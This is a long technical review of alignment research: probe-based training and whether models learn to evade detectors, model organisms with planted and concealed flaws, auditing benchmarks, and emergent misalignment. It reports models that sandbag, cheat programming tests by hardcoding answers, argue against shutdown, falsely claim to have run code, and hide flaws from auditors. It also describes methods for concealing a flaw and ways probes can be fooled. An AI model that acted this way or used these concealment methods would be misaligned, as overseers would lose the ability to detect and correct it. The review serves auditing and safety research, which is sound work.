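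Developers can block a chosen concept in several ways. They can delete the examples or words that teach it, or subtract a measure of the concept from the reward, which the paper calls reward shaping. They can also add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unprompted. Or they can steer the model towards the behaviour during training, so that it learns less of the behaviour itself, and remove the steering afterwards.

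Bhalla and colleagues first tested these methods on traits they had planted in 5 percent of the training prompts, including overconfidence and a tendency to mention goblins. All four methods reduced the traits, although deleting words worked less well for broad ones. Their later experiments confirmed that a trait planted in separate examples is easier to remove than one that is spread throughout ordinary data.

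One of these targeted a single kind of formatting, such as bold text or emojis. Deleting words and shaping the reward worked best, but often suppressed other kinds of formatting too. Autoencoder features were more selective but left more of the targeted formatting in place, perhaps because each feature covered only some uses of that formatting.

The results on dangerous requests were more encouraging. DPO on Dolci weakened refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Adding a prompt did not consistently help.

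The narrower behaviours were harder to block. On average, the best method reduced flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions and invented links, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fan fiction did not stop the model from learning to write more of it, possibly because other examples taught related behaviour. The formula assumes that concepts contribute independently, and the researchers blame many of their failures on this assumption.

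Reward shaping barely changed general flattery, because the model already had this flaw before DPO and the preference data contained little information about it. The team could easily make a model more playful, though it lost more general ability as its playfulness increased. Controlling the preference data therefore works best when the data contain a clear signal for the behaviour, and it does not reliably remove flaws that a model learned earlier.

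### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some AI safety researchers call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". They fear that a model trained against a detector will learn to evade it while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Developers would then lose the detector as an independent check.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes the taboo against training on activations in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). A critic replying to his post argues that activations might deserve special treatment because developers who train only on a model's answers can still check its written reasoning, and then its activations, for problems. If they also train on the activations and the signs of trouble disappear, they may have no unused evidence left to tell whether the model has been repaired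 or has become harder to read.

Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist and a co-author of both papers, accepts part of this argument. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he writes that sending gradients straight through a probe trains the model to produce activations that mislead the probe. He says deleting an unwanted concept's direction from the gradient also fails, because the model learns to represent the concept differently. He instead recommends "not fighting backprop" (the procedure that calculates gradients), by which he means that training should leave the model an easy, acceptable way to improve.

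Nanda suggests this might work because training tends to find the easiest change that improves the score. The detector has to be extremely robust if breaking it is the only way to do well, but if the model can also do well by behaving better, breaking the detector only has to be harder than that. A model in RLFR can earn a high reward by retracting a false claim, which is probably easier than finding text that misleads a probe on another copy of the model.

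He is more worried about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, because this could push a model towards activations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed during training, he expects that researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. Another participant worries that rewards may be worse than direct gradients, because a model might learn to evade probes in general instead of one in particular. A point raised in favour of rewards is that developers have long trained language models with reward models, many of which resemble a probe on the last layer, without any obvious damage to interpretability.

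RLFR provides some evidence for Goodfire's side. The probes that detect false claims caught 62 percent of them in the original model's uninterrupted answers and 61 percent in the trained model's. The grading probes also chose responses equally well using the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. Goodfire fairly calls this "only a first data point". The training never directly rewarded the model for evading the detection probes, so their continued accuracy is weak evidence against the critics' fear. Training put more pressure on the grading probes, but for only 360 steps, and the researchers did not check whether unrelated detectors, such as those for deception, still worked.

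Other research also supports the critics, finding that models can keep an unwanted behaviour while detectors that read their activations become much less reliable. Bhalla and colleagues found a milder effect in their safeguards experiment, where they tried to strengthen refusals by applying a refusal steering vector to the preferred answers during training. Afterwards the vector had less influence on the model, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly restored that influence. Steering on the rejected answers instead, to cancel the unwanted lesson, preserved the vector better. These results support McGrath's principle, but they also show that an apparently reasonable design can weaken a tool.

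An internal signal can also be a poor target even if the model does nothing to evade it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports that autoencoder features in a robot's control network were related to success in a small pilot. Choosing actions by these features greatly increased the internal reward but did not make the robot more successful. The experiment involved no further training, so the features were a poor guide to success from the start.

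McGrath proposes keeping an independent check by training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training requires tools that use little compute, but a test before release can use slower ones, such as a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He concedes that tools based on the same assumptions could fail together. Nanda does not know whether training against a probe would also break these slower tools. He also considers interpretability unproven as a final test, because he trusts no existing lie detector for language models.

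The participants also disagree about commercial incentives. One critic expects Goodfire to sell its methods to the companies that build the most powerful models. Another, who does not claim to know Goodfire's plans, fears that such companies will use any method that seems to help unless someone shows that it makes models harder to interpret. Nanda doubts that selling to large developers is Goodfire's main plan, partly because of conversations with Goodfire and partly because those developers could build such methods themselves. He adds that other researchers can test whether the methods damage detectors, even if Goodfire does not.

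Hallucination is a favourable case for the defenders because Gemini could check the claims on the web independently of the probes. If the model had learned to fool the grading probes, a gap between their scores and Gemini's could have revealed it. Nobody can look up whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test, and critics most want to keep a detector out of training for this kind of flaw. A fair test of the dispute would therefore need a model with a hidden flaw that the researchers already know about, and detectors that were not used to train it.

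## Models given hidden flaws on purpose

Researchers rarely find a model whose hidden flaw they already know, so they build one, called a model organism, to test auditing methods. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. Researchers know how a model organism misbehaves and on which inputs because they planted the flaw, so they can check the auditor's answer. Finding the flaw is still a real test of a method because the weights that produce the misbehaviour are as opaque as those in any other language model.

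Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, argued for building such models at Anthropic. They saw little strong evidence about AI systems that deceive their training process or their operators. One case that worried them was a model that performs well in training so that developers will deploy it, then pursues a different goal. They proposed creating such failures in the laboratory instead of waiting for them to appear.

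In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave only when the input contains a certain trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived standard safety training. Training on inputs designed to provoke the misbehaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger better, which hid the flaw instead of removing it.

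### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and his colleagues (2025) set up a blind contest to find a planted flaw. They trained a language model to pursue reward-model sycophancy and to conceal that objective. Reward-model sycophancy means seeking high scores from reward models, the networks that score answers during training, whatever the user wants.

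*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques available. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting the active features. The study also introduced persona sampling, which makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

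The game showed that a blind audit can succeed, but with four teams and several techniques, it is weak evidence about which technique made the difference. In a second game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) planted sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities, and auditors with only black-box access could not identify the sandbagging models.

People are also awkward instruments for this kind of measurement. Once a team has learned the answer, it cannot play the same game again. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents and ran them on the same model. Researchers can repeat such an audit as often as they like, with and without a given tool, and measure how much the tool adds:

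$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{flaw found} \mid \text{chat and tool}) - P(\text{flaw found} \mid \text{chat only})$$

### Ways of planting and concealing a flaw

AuditBench applies this idea to 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and a third passes impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of teaching the model to deny it.

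The most direct way to plant a behaviour is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations. The researchers had a version of Claude act out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, mixed these with 3,000 ordinary ones, and trained Llama to imitate the answers.

The other way is to train the model on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. The researchers generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which an assistant called PRISM-4 was observed showing the behaviour. After training on these documents, Llama shows the behaviour when told in its instructions that it is PRISM-4.

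Many of the resulting models revealed their flaws when asked directly, which would make an audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected prompts that had led to such answers and rewrote the answers to remove the revealing parts. They trained half the models only to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with KTO, which also treats the original answers as bad examples. The models trained with KTO revealed their flaws less often.

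Szablewski and colleagues plant behaviours in two further ways. One is preference training with DPO, in which the preferred answer in each pair shows the flaw. Like fine-tuning on demonstrations or documents, DPO usually comes after a developer has finished training the model, and all the new examples concern the flaw.

Real flaws are more likely to arise from a small part of a large and varied dataset. To imitate this, Szablewski and colleagues used OLMo2-1B, a small model whose developers published its whole training pipeline. They repeated its preference training after changing some of the data to favour a chosen flaw. Depending on the flaw, they rewrote existing answers, added suitable pairs from other datasets or generated new ones.

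### What helped an investigating agent

The investigator in AuditBench is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model being audited, give it instructions and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counts the audit as a success if any of the ten is right, which is a generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each of 13 set-ups.

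| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, persona sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0 |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without a conversation format. Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer for it. Neither helped when the agent had to write its own prompts, and the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. But both helped a great deal when a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results together.

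No white-box tool did as well as these three. The agent could use a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models trained on documents and with the milder concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on models trained on demonstrations. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered success by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

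The best black-box result also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. Text completion with a helper model found the behaviour in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of audits of the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58 percent and the four groups are equal in size, so it must have averaged only about 31 percent on the two groups trained on demonstrations. A model trained on documents may reproduce something like them when it continues raw text. On the hardest group, which combines demonstrations with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

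Some of the white-box tools' advantage on easier models could come from tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the milder concealment training, and the results include behaviours from these models.

White-box tools did help with particular flaws. Using chat alone, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 audits of a model trained on documents. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the bias in eight audits, after noticing features about AI governance and asking about policy. With the activation oracle, it found the bias in 14. None of the white-box tools revealed the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. Persona sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

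The agent often failed to guess the flaw even when its tools gave it useful evidence, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In the model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about code and never tested for cheating. Steering towards honesty made the agent less successful because the steered model often admitted to flaws it did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, so the results show only how well each tool works with this agent.

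### Traces left by narrow training

An auditor who also has the model from before the flaw was planted can compare the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the planted flaw. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

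$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{ft}} - h_i^{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{\text{ft}}$ and $h_i^{\text{base}}$ are the fine-tuned and original models' activations for text $i$, and $n$ is the number of texts. The average difference was very informative about the training data, even though none of the texts concerned its subject. The researchers converted it into words with Patchscope, a tool that inserts a vector into a model while it processes a simple repeating pattern and records which words the model predicts next. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". When they steered the same model with the average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing a cake recipe.

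The team tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. It gave this evidence to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified at least the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms and most of the details for 30 percent. The corresponding figures for an agent without the evidence were 39 percent and 1 percent, even with 50 prompts.

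Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always being ready for that subject. They tested this by restoring the original activation along $\bar\delta$ and leaving everything else alone:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\, h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\, \bar\delta^\top}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}$$

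If $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, and the original and fine-tuned activations are $(1, 3)$ and $(5, 2)$, the result is $(1, 2)$. This change made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were a side effect of narrow training.

Broad training for conversation left little or no trace of this kind, so a method that finds planted flaws through the trace might fail on flaws that arise in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into a model organism's training data. Adding even one unrelated example for every ten about the flaw weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the subject. However, some models also learned the false facts less well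 when unrelated text was added.

### One flaw planted in seven ways

A weaker trace may reflect a weaker flaw. AuditBench has a similar problem, because its different versions of a model with the same behaviour may not show it equally often. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues measured a quirk expression rate, the share of answers to a fixed set of relevant prompts that show the behaviour. They adjusted the amount of training and its step size until different versions of the same quirk had similar rates. Nearly all the rates were within six percentage points of the rate for the version whose original preference training included the flaw.

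The researchers planted three harmless quirks: eight false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made seven versions of the model for each quirk. One had the quirk in its original preference data, and the other six learned it from demonstrations, documents or later preference training, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. They repeated this with Gemma-3-1B and, including some extra versions, made 61 models in total.

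The researchers also checked that the quirks were hidden. On average, the models showed them in only 0.14 percent of answers to unrelated prompts, and an investigator who saw ordinary answers learned almost nothing. The exceptions were submarine models trained on documents, and the researchers left these models out of the main comparison.

They then applied four white-box tools to activations or differences in activations: an activation oracle, steering with the difference, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that first corrects for how later layers transform an activation, which makes readings from early layers more useful. A language model that did not know the quirk tried to guess it from the oracle and steering results. For the two lenses, a judge that knew the quirk measured how much probability they assigned to relevant words. A high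 lens score therefore means that the information is present, but an auditor might still overlook it.

Versions of the same quirk often differed greatly in how easy they were to read, and no method of planting a quirk consistently made it the easiest to read. The oracle and steering did worst or second worst on the version with the flaw in its original preference data, for every quirk and both base models. With the logit lens, however, that version of the Italian food quirk was not among the hardest to read.

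The examples may account for part of the effect. For Italian food, the researchers rewrote answers in the original dataset for one version and used other data for the later preference training. In a separate experiment with submarines, changing the source of the examples altered readability even when the planting method and expression rate stayed the same.

Distillation made the quirks even harder to find. The researchers used a model with a quirk to write answers, then trained a clean model of the other type to imitate them. The table shows how often the investigator identified the quirk when using an activation oracle.

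| Models | Quirk identified (%) |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1 |
| Flaw in the original preference data | 10.8 |
| Students of models trained on demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Students of models with later preference training | 6.0 |
| Students of models with the flaw in the original preference data | 4.8 |

Students show the quirk about as often as their teachers, so weaker misbehaviour does not explain these drops. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that hand-made training data have an unnatural style that leaves its own mark on a model. A student learns the quirk only from the teacher's normal writing, so it would not pick up this mark. Distillation also takes far fewer resources than repeating a developer's preference training.

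Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the oracle on OLMo, accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two and changed little in four. These results support mixing less strongly than those of Minder and colleagues, although the two groups used different models and some different tools.

The study is limited to small models with harmless quirks, and its most realistic method changes only one stage of training. Flaws from earlier stages might be even harder to read. The tools also did better when they compared a model with its original, but an outside auditor of a commercial model may not have a suitable original.

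### Keeping a model organism close to its original

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) worry about a different kind of unrealistic model, because training can plant a flaw but damage everything else. They examined two of the baking models that gave the planted answers equally often, about 71 percent of the time. One replied normally to an ordinary question, while the other repeated itself until the text made no sense. Nobody would deploy the second model, so a tool's success or failure on it is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on models people use.

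They propose three criteria for a model organism. It should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep its general abilities, which they measure with a knowledge test (MMLU), a conversation test (MT-Bench) and, for medical models, accuracy on medical questions. Its outputs and activations should also look natural. To test the outputs, they ask a language model to tell the organism's written reasoning from the original model's, and ideally it guesses right only half the time. To test the activations, they use the method of Minder and colleagues and count how many of the words it produces are relevant to the planted flaw, where fewer is better.

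Training that strengthens the flaw usually makes the other criteria worse. Wang and colleagues therefore take a model with a strong flaw and move its weights part of the way back:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{flaw}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model's weights and $W_{\text{flaw}}$ is the trained model's weights. If a weight was 2.0 originally and 3.0 after training, $q = 0.8$ gives 2.8. With LoRA, this means multiplying the learned change in the weights by $q$.

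The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with three planted medical biases: towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. In one model with the age bias, the behaviour was as common at $q = 0.8$ as at full strength but fell below the researchers' minimum at 0.6 and lower. The best merged models had the highest combined scores for all three biases. Preference training preserved more medical accuracy than fine-tuning on answers.

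Mixing in general chat data made the written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. The models had picked up the style of the added text, such as its frequent bullet points. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against chat data, contrary to Minder and colleagues. The medical models that Wang and colleagues tested had almost no readable trace, so mixing could do harm but had little to fix. Mixing may still be worth its side effects for a model trained on thousands of documents about one subject.

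The more important result is that the logit lens tended to reveal quirks better in organisms whose general abilities were closer to those of the original model. Wang and colleagues found this when they re-examined 19 OLMo models from the Lottery experiments. How well the lens revealed the quirks had a correlation of 0.76 with the knowledge test, 0.61 with conversation and 0.58 with natural reasoning, where 1 would mean that the models had the same order on both measures.

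The researchers found a similar link in Pando, another collection of model organisms, which follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They retrained 80 of these models with DPO, and the logit lens improved most on those whose knowledge and conversational ability recovered most. They ran nine tools on these models and highlight the link for the logit lens.

### Hidden from one tool, readable with another

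The two papers' results seem to conflict. In the Lottery experiments, the most realistic training tended to hide a quirk, but in the re-analysis, models closer to their originals were easier to read. This is partly because the papers use different standards of realism, and a model can meet either one without meeting the other. Szablewski and colleagues imitate the process by which a flaw might arise, while Wang and colleagues measure how little the finished model has changed in other ways.

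Steering with a difference in activations works well when narrow training has left a constant trace of its subject, and spreading the flaw through ordinary data can weaken that trace. The logit lens, which turns activations into words, may work poorly on a model whose general language ability is damaged. More careful training could therefore make steering less effective and the logit lens more effective. Wang and colleagues found that preference training in the Lottery suite preserved general abilities better than fine-tuning, so the same model may well be hard to read with an oracle and easier to read with the logit lens. The exception for Italian food fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

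Under the activation criterion, a model counts as natural if the difference between its activations and the original model's does not reveal the planted flaw. The conflict therefore disappears by definition, because improving a model's score on this criterion makes the flaw harder to find by comparing activations, though not necessarily with other tools.

The re-analysis is also too small to support a general rule. Its 19 models have three quirks between them, and some quirks are more readable than others, so differences between the quirks may explain some of the correlation.

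The results from Wang and colleagues' own medical models are mixed. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models with higher medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed less in models that kept more of their conversational ability (correlation −0.40). These are different measures of ability, but both correlations should be positive if flaws are simply easier to read in models closer to the original. The researchers describe their results as correlational and warn that people could train models to score well on the criteria without making them realistic.

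A tool that finds a flaw in one model organism may therefore miss the same flaw in another. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several kinds of organism with matched expression rates, including distilled ones. Even these tests would not show how well the results apply to flaws that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also acknowledges this limitation in its evaluation of interpretability tools.

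### A check on the planted flaws

A model with a planted flaw is useful for testing only if it actually has that flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues report that every AuditBench model based on Llama showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a stricter standard for the versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Under conditions registered in advance, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half its answers to suitable prompts. Its rate also had to exceed the original's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

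Seven of the 13 models passed. The six failures included the models that were supposed to flatter users, favour Russian interests and promote themselves. A model can fail the second condition because the original already behaves in much the same way. If both often flatter users, for instance, an auditor would struggle to tell them apart. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the six failed models may therefore have had little to find. The check depends on the chosen prompts and judge, and it does not cover the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results.

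### Detecting a flaw by how easily a model learns it

Kane and colleagues needed the check for their own detection method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, which assumes that a model with a hidden behaviour needs less training to show it openly than a model without it. An auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, but updates only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights. If the auditor updates all of them, most models learn the behaviour even if they didn't already have it, and if the auditor updates too few, no model learns it.

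To allow for differences in how well models learn a behaviour at all, the researchers divide the score after limited training by the score after full training:

$$R = \frac{e(M_{T,p})}{e(M_{T,1})}$$

Here $e$ is a judge's score for the behaviour, $T$ is the number of training steps and $p$ is the share of weights updated. If a suspect model scores 60 after limited training and 80 after full training, $R = 0.75$. A comparison model that scores 10 and 80 has $R = 0.125$, so the suspect is much more likely to have had the behaviour before the training.

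In the first experiment, the researchers gave five copies of Qwen3-8B different flaws, such as ignoring obvious dangers or arguing against being shut down. Each flaw appeared only when the instructions said that nobody would review the answers. For each flawed model, the researchers also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. Ten attempts to trick the models into revealing their flaws failed to distinguish the flawed models from the comparison models, but fine-tuning 5 percent of the weights distinguished them for all five flaws. The fine-tuning examples did not mention whether anyone would review the answers, so an auditor could use this method without knowing what triggers a flaw.

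The method also distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10 to 20 percent of the weights. The 200 examples for each model showed a related behaviour instead of the planted one. Those for the model that opposed AI regulation contained dismissals of safety checks and arguments for deploying powerful systems quickly. Unlike the original, the AuditBench models had already been through extra fine-tuning, so this comparison is less well controlled than the first, and some of the difference may come from fine-tuning in general.

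Kane and colleagues then studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any, but a large search for prompts had found no tendency to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for false claims about code and 0 for each of the other two behaviours. Gemma-3-27B can express apparent distress after repeated failures, and it likewise needed fewer weights to learn to do so than to learn to answer in Greek or add references to birds.

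These results are a first step towards testing detection outside model organisms, although the researchers chose natural behaviours that others had already found. They have not measured how often the method misses a flaw or reports one that isn't there, or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method doesn't need access to activations, so a company could in principle offer it to outsiders through a modified fine-tuning service. An auditor can't use it to find out which situation triggers a behaviour, and must already suspect the behaviour specifically enough to write examples of it.

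## Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour, and how lasting the repairs are

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a model on examples of it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow flaw can also produce a much broader one. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Someone checking the training examples would have found insecure code but no sign of the broader flaw.

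The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment whatever the subject, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of trained refusals does not fully explain it.

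Reinforcement learning can also cause broad misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed this by rewarding o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information about how to misbehave than a written example does. They suggest that the model may already contain a representation of broad misbehaviour that training can easily bring out.

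Researchers measure the effect by asking the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and having another model grade the answers. In the table, the GPT-OSS figures come from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen figures from *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026), and the OLMo figures from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026).

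| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Insecure code | 1.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bad medical advice and ordinary chat, half each | 0.5 | 28.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Wrong advice on cars, careers or education | under 5 | over 40 |

The studies used different questions and judges, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Turner and colleagues (2025) reached 40 percent in models with as few as 14 billion weights, while 99 percent of the answers were coherent. Training on insecure code had less effect on Qwen3-8B, which reached 13 or 14 percent, and too little effect on Qwen3-4B for He and colleagues to study it.

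Training on mistakes that people make naturally was less harmful in OpenAI's tests. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time after training on vulnerable code or poor maths answers written by people, excluding stages of training at which it had become incoherent. But a low score does not rule out other damage. When the team trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, the model scored zero for misalignment on the main questions but became more deceptive.

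### A shared direction and a toxic persona

Turner and colleagues also found that a rank-one addition to one weight matrix in one layer is enough to cause broad misbehaviour. ROME uses the same form of edit to change a fact. The addition shifts the matrix's output only along a single direction, so it works like a steering vector whose strength varies with the text.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) calculated a direction for misalignment by subtracting a model's average activation during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Ablating it made many misaligned models more aligned, which suggests that misalignment arises through partly the same mechanism in models with different training.

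The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. The team measured how much each feature's average strength rose after fine-tuning on bad data, and selected the 1,000 that rose most. It then steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 percent of the answers incoherent.

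The most powerful of these features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o makes the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppresses their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

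Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, and these characters also misbehave in other ways. A simplified calculation shows how a few examples could be enough. Suppose a model always wrote as either an ordinary or a toxic character, and updated the odds between them after seeing a set of bad answers $D$:

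$$\frac{P(\text{toxic} \mid D)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{ordinary})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{toxic})}{P(D \mid \text{ordinary})}$$

If the toxic character starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and is ten times as likely as the alternative to write each bad answer, four bad answers raise the odds to 10 to 1. Fine-tuning does not perform this calculation, but it tends to favour the toxic character in a similar way, because strengthening that character makes the bad answers more probable and so lowers the training error. Some support for this explanation comes from outside the autoencoder. After training on wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes referred in its written reasoning to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT".

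The steering results are good evidence that the direction can cause and suppress misalignment, but they do not prove that fine-tuning works mainly through it. A strong enough intervention at one layer can override a change made elsewhere, as Hase and colleagues found with edited facts. The toxic persona feature also accounts for only part of the behaviour. Steering with it increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which come from other features, such as one for satire. Each misaligned model has its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduces any of these mixtures.

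It is also unclear why a model becomes generally malicious when it could learn only to give bad medical advice. Epifano reports that Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that this narrow solution exists, but that training produces it only when a penalty is added for changing the model's other behaviour. The broad solution is more stable and efficient. These findings describe how training behaves, but they do not explain what in the original text made the broad solution easier to learn.

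The toxic persona feature may be most useful as an early warning of misalignment. It separated every misaligned model in the OpenAI study from every aligned one, although the researchers had picked it partly because it rose in many of the same models. A better test mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. The feature rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the examples were incorrect, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was incorrect. The feature also became more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests.

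### Good examples and inoculation

The simplest repair is more fine-tuning on good examples. The OpenAI team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1 percent, due to a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5 percent, but the resulting model still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Examples from another subject may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour without undoing the narrow training that caused it.

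Two later results, both cited by Epifano, make this quick recovery less reassuring. Rao and colleagues (2026) found that apparently rapid repairs largely disappear when the compared answers are the same length. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can remove misalignment on the standard questions but leave it in place for prompts that resemble the original training data, so a developer who tested only the standard questions would think the repair had worked.

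Other methods try to prevent the model from learning the broad flaw. One ablates an unwanted direction throughout fine-tuning, so that training cannot lower the model's error by using it, then stops the ablation afterwards. This works only if the model does not find another way to represent the same thing. McGrath says models do find another way when developers delete a concept's direction from the gradient. He and his colleagues did not include the ablation method in their comparison of repairs.

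Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues described in 2026, needs no access to activations. Like the prompts that Bhalla and colleagues tried with preference data, it adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour and is used only during training. Because the instruction already prompts the bad answers, training does less to make the model behave badly without it. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B was trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without the instruction, it gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 29.5 percent after ordinary training on the same code. The method only helps developers who know before training that their data may be harmful.

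### Correcting bad answers or deleting them

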